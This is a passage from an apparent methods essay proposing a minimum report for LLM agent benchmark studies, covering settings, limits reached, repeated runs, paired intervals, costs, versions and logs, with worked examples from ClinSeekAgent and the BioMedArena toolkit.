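| Temperature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Round budget | No | No | Yes |
| Tool-result length limit | No | No | Partly: context cap and compression |
| Rule at the limit | No | No | Partly: stopping rule |
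| Reasoning budget | Partly: maximum token length | No | No |
| F1 averaging | Partly: evaluation metrics | No | No |

Together, the three checklists fully cover only the first three settings. An author could satisfy the TRIPOD-LLM item on metrics by writing "F1" without explaining how they averaged it. They could also report a stopping rule of 50 steps without stating whether an unfinished run scores zero. None of the checklists requires authors to report how often each model reached a limit.

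### A minimum report

Eight items would fill these gaps. Each would expose a particular error:

1. **Every setting, as the model received it.** This includes the rule at each limit and the formula for averaging F1. If a service rejects a setting, the entry should be "provider's default". Otherwise readers may take settings to be equal when a gateway has dropped one of them.

2. **How often each model reached each limit.** A limit that stopped a third of one model's runs may explain its rank, while a limit that no run reached probably made little difference. In the coding study by Arjmandi, the harness cancelled 81 runs for taking too long, and 22 of them had already produced a correct solution. An early plan had counted such runs as failures, but the final scoring gave credit for the work done so far. With the counts, readers can see how much depends on that choice.

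3. **The results of repeated runs for every model.** These show whether a high score was a lucky one. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass@k and pass^k next to the average. In one of their harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs and 15.5% in all five.

4. **A paired interval for every claimed difference.** Without one, readers can't tell whether a lead could be due to chance.

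5. **At least one alternative setting for any limit that runs reached.** This exposes a ranking that holds only at one limit. Ideally, testers resume the stopped runs from their logs with a higher limit. If they start those questions again instead, some runs will finish the second time by luck, and the higher limit will look more useful than it is.

6. **Tokens, money and time per question.** These show whether a better score came with higher spending. Costs are needed for every model, because a change of harness can affect them in opposite ways. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' experiment, replacing the minimal harness with the full one lowered GPT-5.4's cost from $34.19 to $23.05 but raised GLM-5.1's from $12.54 to $21.39.

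7. **The exact model version, the host and the dates of the runs.** Two tests may otherwise compare different models under one name. Before each scored phase, Arjmandi checked which version the service returned, and found that a request for "gpt-5.5" went to a version dated 23 April 2026. Asking the model is unreliable: DeepSeek V3.2 gave three different dates for the end of its training data.

8. **Logs of every run.** Others can use these to find errors that the testers missed, or to recalculate the results under another rule.

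Arjmandi's study shows the value of raw usage records. Some harnesses' input token counts include text the provider has stored from earlier calls, while others count it separately. The study's software ignored this difference and overstated some costs by a factor of five to eight. Arjmandi published a corrected version based on the raw usage records for each turn, but 58 runs on the Anthropic account had no record, so it remained unclear which of two harnesses had cost less with Claude Opus 4.8.

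Readers can also use logs to find correct answers that lack support. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), agents search complete medical scans and must mark the evidence for their answers. GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 on lung scans for its answers alone, but 0.03 when the evidence also had to be correct. The harness records each action, its inputs and the state of the image viewer, so others can replay the steps that led to an answer.

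The owner of a closed model may withdraw it. As a precaution, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends keeping transcripts where possible and disclosing when the vendor doesn't guarantee a stable version during the study.

### The minimum report for ClinSeekAgent

Wu and colleagues already publish much of this information:

| Item | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
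| Settings | Limits, temperature policy, F1 formula, reasoning settings for four model families | Default temperatures; reasoning settings for MiniMax M2.7 and Nemotron 3 Super; the setting Claude Opus 5 actually received |
| Limits reached | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 "frequently" ran out of output tokens | Counts for every model and limit |
| Repeated runs | Five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the text and image questions | Repeats for other models; any repeats on AgentEHR |
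| Paired intervals | Agent mode against Curated Input; trained model against its untrained version | Trained model against the closed models |
| Alternative settings | A single round of searches, with two models | A higher output limit for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 |
| Cost | 5 to 10 model calls per question for the two main models | Tokens, money and time |
| Version and host | Model names; a gateway for most models, own machines for two | Dated versions, dates of the runs, names of the hosts |
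| Logs | A plan to release raw outputs, question identifiers and code | Terms of access for logs that contain patient data |

If their logs are complete, Wu and colleagues could fill most of these gaps without running another question. They could count the runs that reached each limit, add up the tokens and calculate the missing intervals. Only the extra repeats and the higher output limit would need new runs.

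The most important missing number is how often GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 needed the extra round. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a related figure comes from training data collection, where 53 of 3,000 runs ended without an answer. If the rate was the same on the test, answering every question could have raised its score by at most 1.8 points.

### Objections to the minimum report

Wu and colleagues repeated only one model, giving the expense of repeated runs as their reason. Their four extra runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in agent mode, on 2,789 questions each, took 11,156 attempts. A second run of all 13 models on the 500 AgentEHR questions would have taken 6,500 attempts and covered the comparison between closed and open models. The cost may not be proportional to the number of attempts, since some models and questions use more tokens than others.

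A smaller check is to run 100 of the AgentEHR questions twice more with each model. This adds 2,600 attempts, or 40%, and gives a first estimate of how much each model's results vary between runs. Even a full comparison of harnesses can be affordable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent about $216 running three models in each of three harnesses. But Bjarnason and colleagues used an average of 426,000 tokens per attempt, so one more run of their 500 tasks would take about 213 million. A team that can't afford repeats should at least report paired intervals, which don't require them.

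Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing logs, but most of the minimum report needs no patient records. For each run, testers could publish a row with these fields:

- question identifier, model and run number
- score, with the counts of correct, wrong and missing labels
- numbers of rounds, tool calls and tokens
- running time
- which limits the run reached and how it ended

Other researchers could use this table to recalculate the averages and paired intervals, or to plot score against budget. The table leaves out the tool results and search terms, which may contain patient details. Researchers who have signed the same data agreement could receive the full logs through a controlled archive, if the agreement allows it.

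Arjmandi took a similar approach with private programming tasks, releasing the test software, analysis code and summary data but not the tasks. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but they can't judge whether the tasks were good.

Another concern is that a standard could lock in poor defaults. If every paper had to use 50 rounds, for example, researchers might keep that limit long after agents needed more. The minimum report avoids this by requiring papers to disclose their settings without prescribing values. Benchmarks with a standard harness can also allow other harnesses. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* has two tracks that use its own harness and a third in which testers can use any system on the same cases.

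Authors who disclose their harness can still choose one that favours their own model, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Requiring results at a second setting for every limit that runs reached makes this harder to hide, but doesn't cover other choices, such as the wording of the instructions.

Authors may ignore long checklists, and readers may skip the completed ones. Some guidelines try to reduce the work. On the TRIPOD-LLM website, for instance, users answer questions about their study's design and see only the relevant items. In agent tests, the harness already has to apply the limits and count the rounds, so it could fill in most of the minimum report automatically. The paper would then need only one short table with a link to the rest.

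### Shared toolkits

If many teams used the same software, they wouldn't each have to build this kind of reporting themselves. *BioMedArena* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that gives access to 166 biomedical benchmarks and 75 tools. It separates six parts of a test so that a tester can change one and keep the others fixed: loading the questions, offering tools, selecting tools, running the harness, managing the context and scoring the answers. Adding a new model often takes fewer than 100 lines of code, and the team publishes its configurations and a trace for each task.

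In one experiment, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all six of the toolkit's harnesses on 149 difficult biology and chemistry questions. Its accuracy ranged from 27.5% to 44.9%. In another, they ran 12 models in one harness on eight benchmarks, with the same model judging the answers throughout. The table shows four of the results on BixBench, a set of 205 questions about biological data:

| Model | No tools | Shared harness |
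|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4% | 85.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22.4% | 35.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 13.2% | 10.7% |

Gemini and Claude are almost level without tools but 32 points apart in the shared harness, and the gap could change in another one.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues also chose the defaults by comparing ways of managing the context on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, then used the best combination for all 12 models. Adding truncation, for example, lowered Claude's accuracy on the 149 questions from 41.6% to 34.9%. By the rule of thumb for paired scores, the standard error of this difference is about 4 points, so the drop could be due to chance. Another model might do better with a different default.

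Using a shared toolkit also doesn't make scores comparable with those from other papers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues report that their best result on each benchmark beat the best published one by 15 points on average. The published results came from other systems, so the gap reflects differences in models, harnesses and scoring.

Papers that use a shared toolkit should state its version and any changes they made, because toolkits need updating as models change. For example, BioMedArena's default harness runs four copies of a model in parallel at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.9 so that they explore different approaches. Claude Opus 5 does not accept these temperatures, so testing it would require changing the harness.
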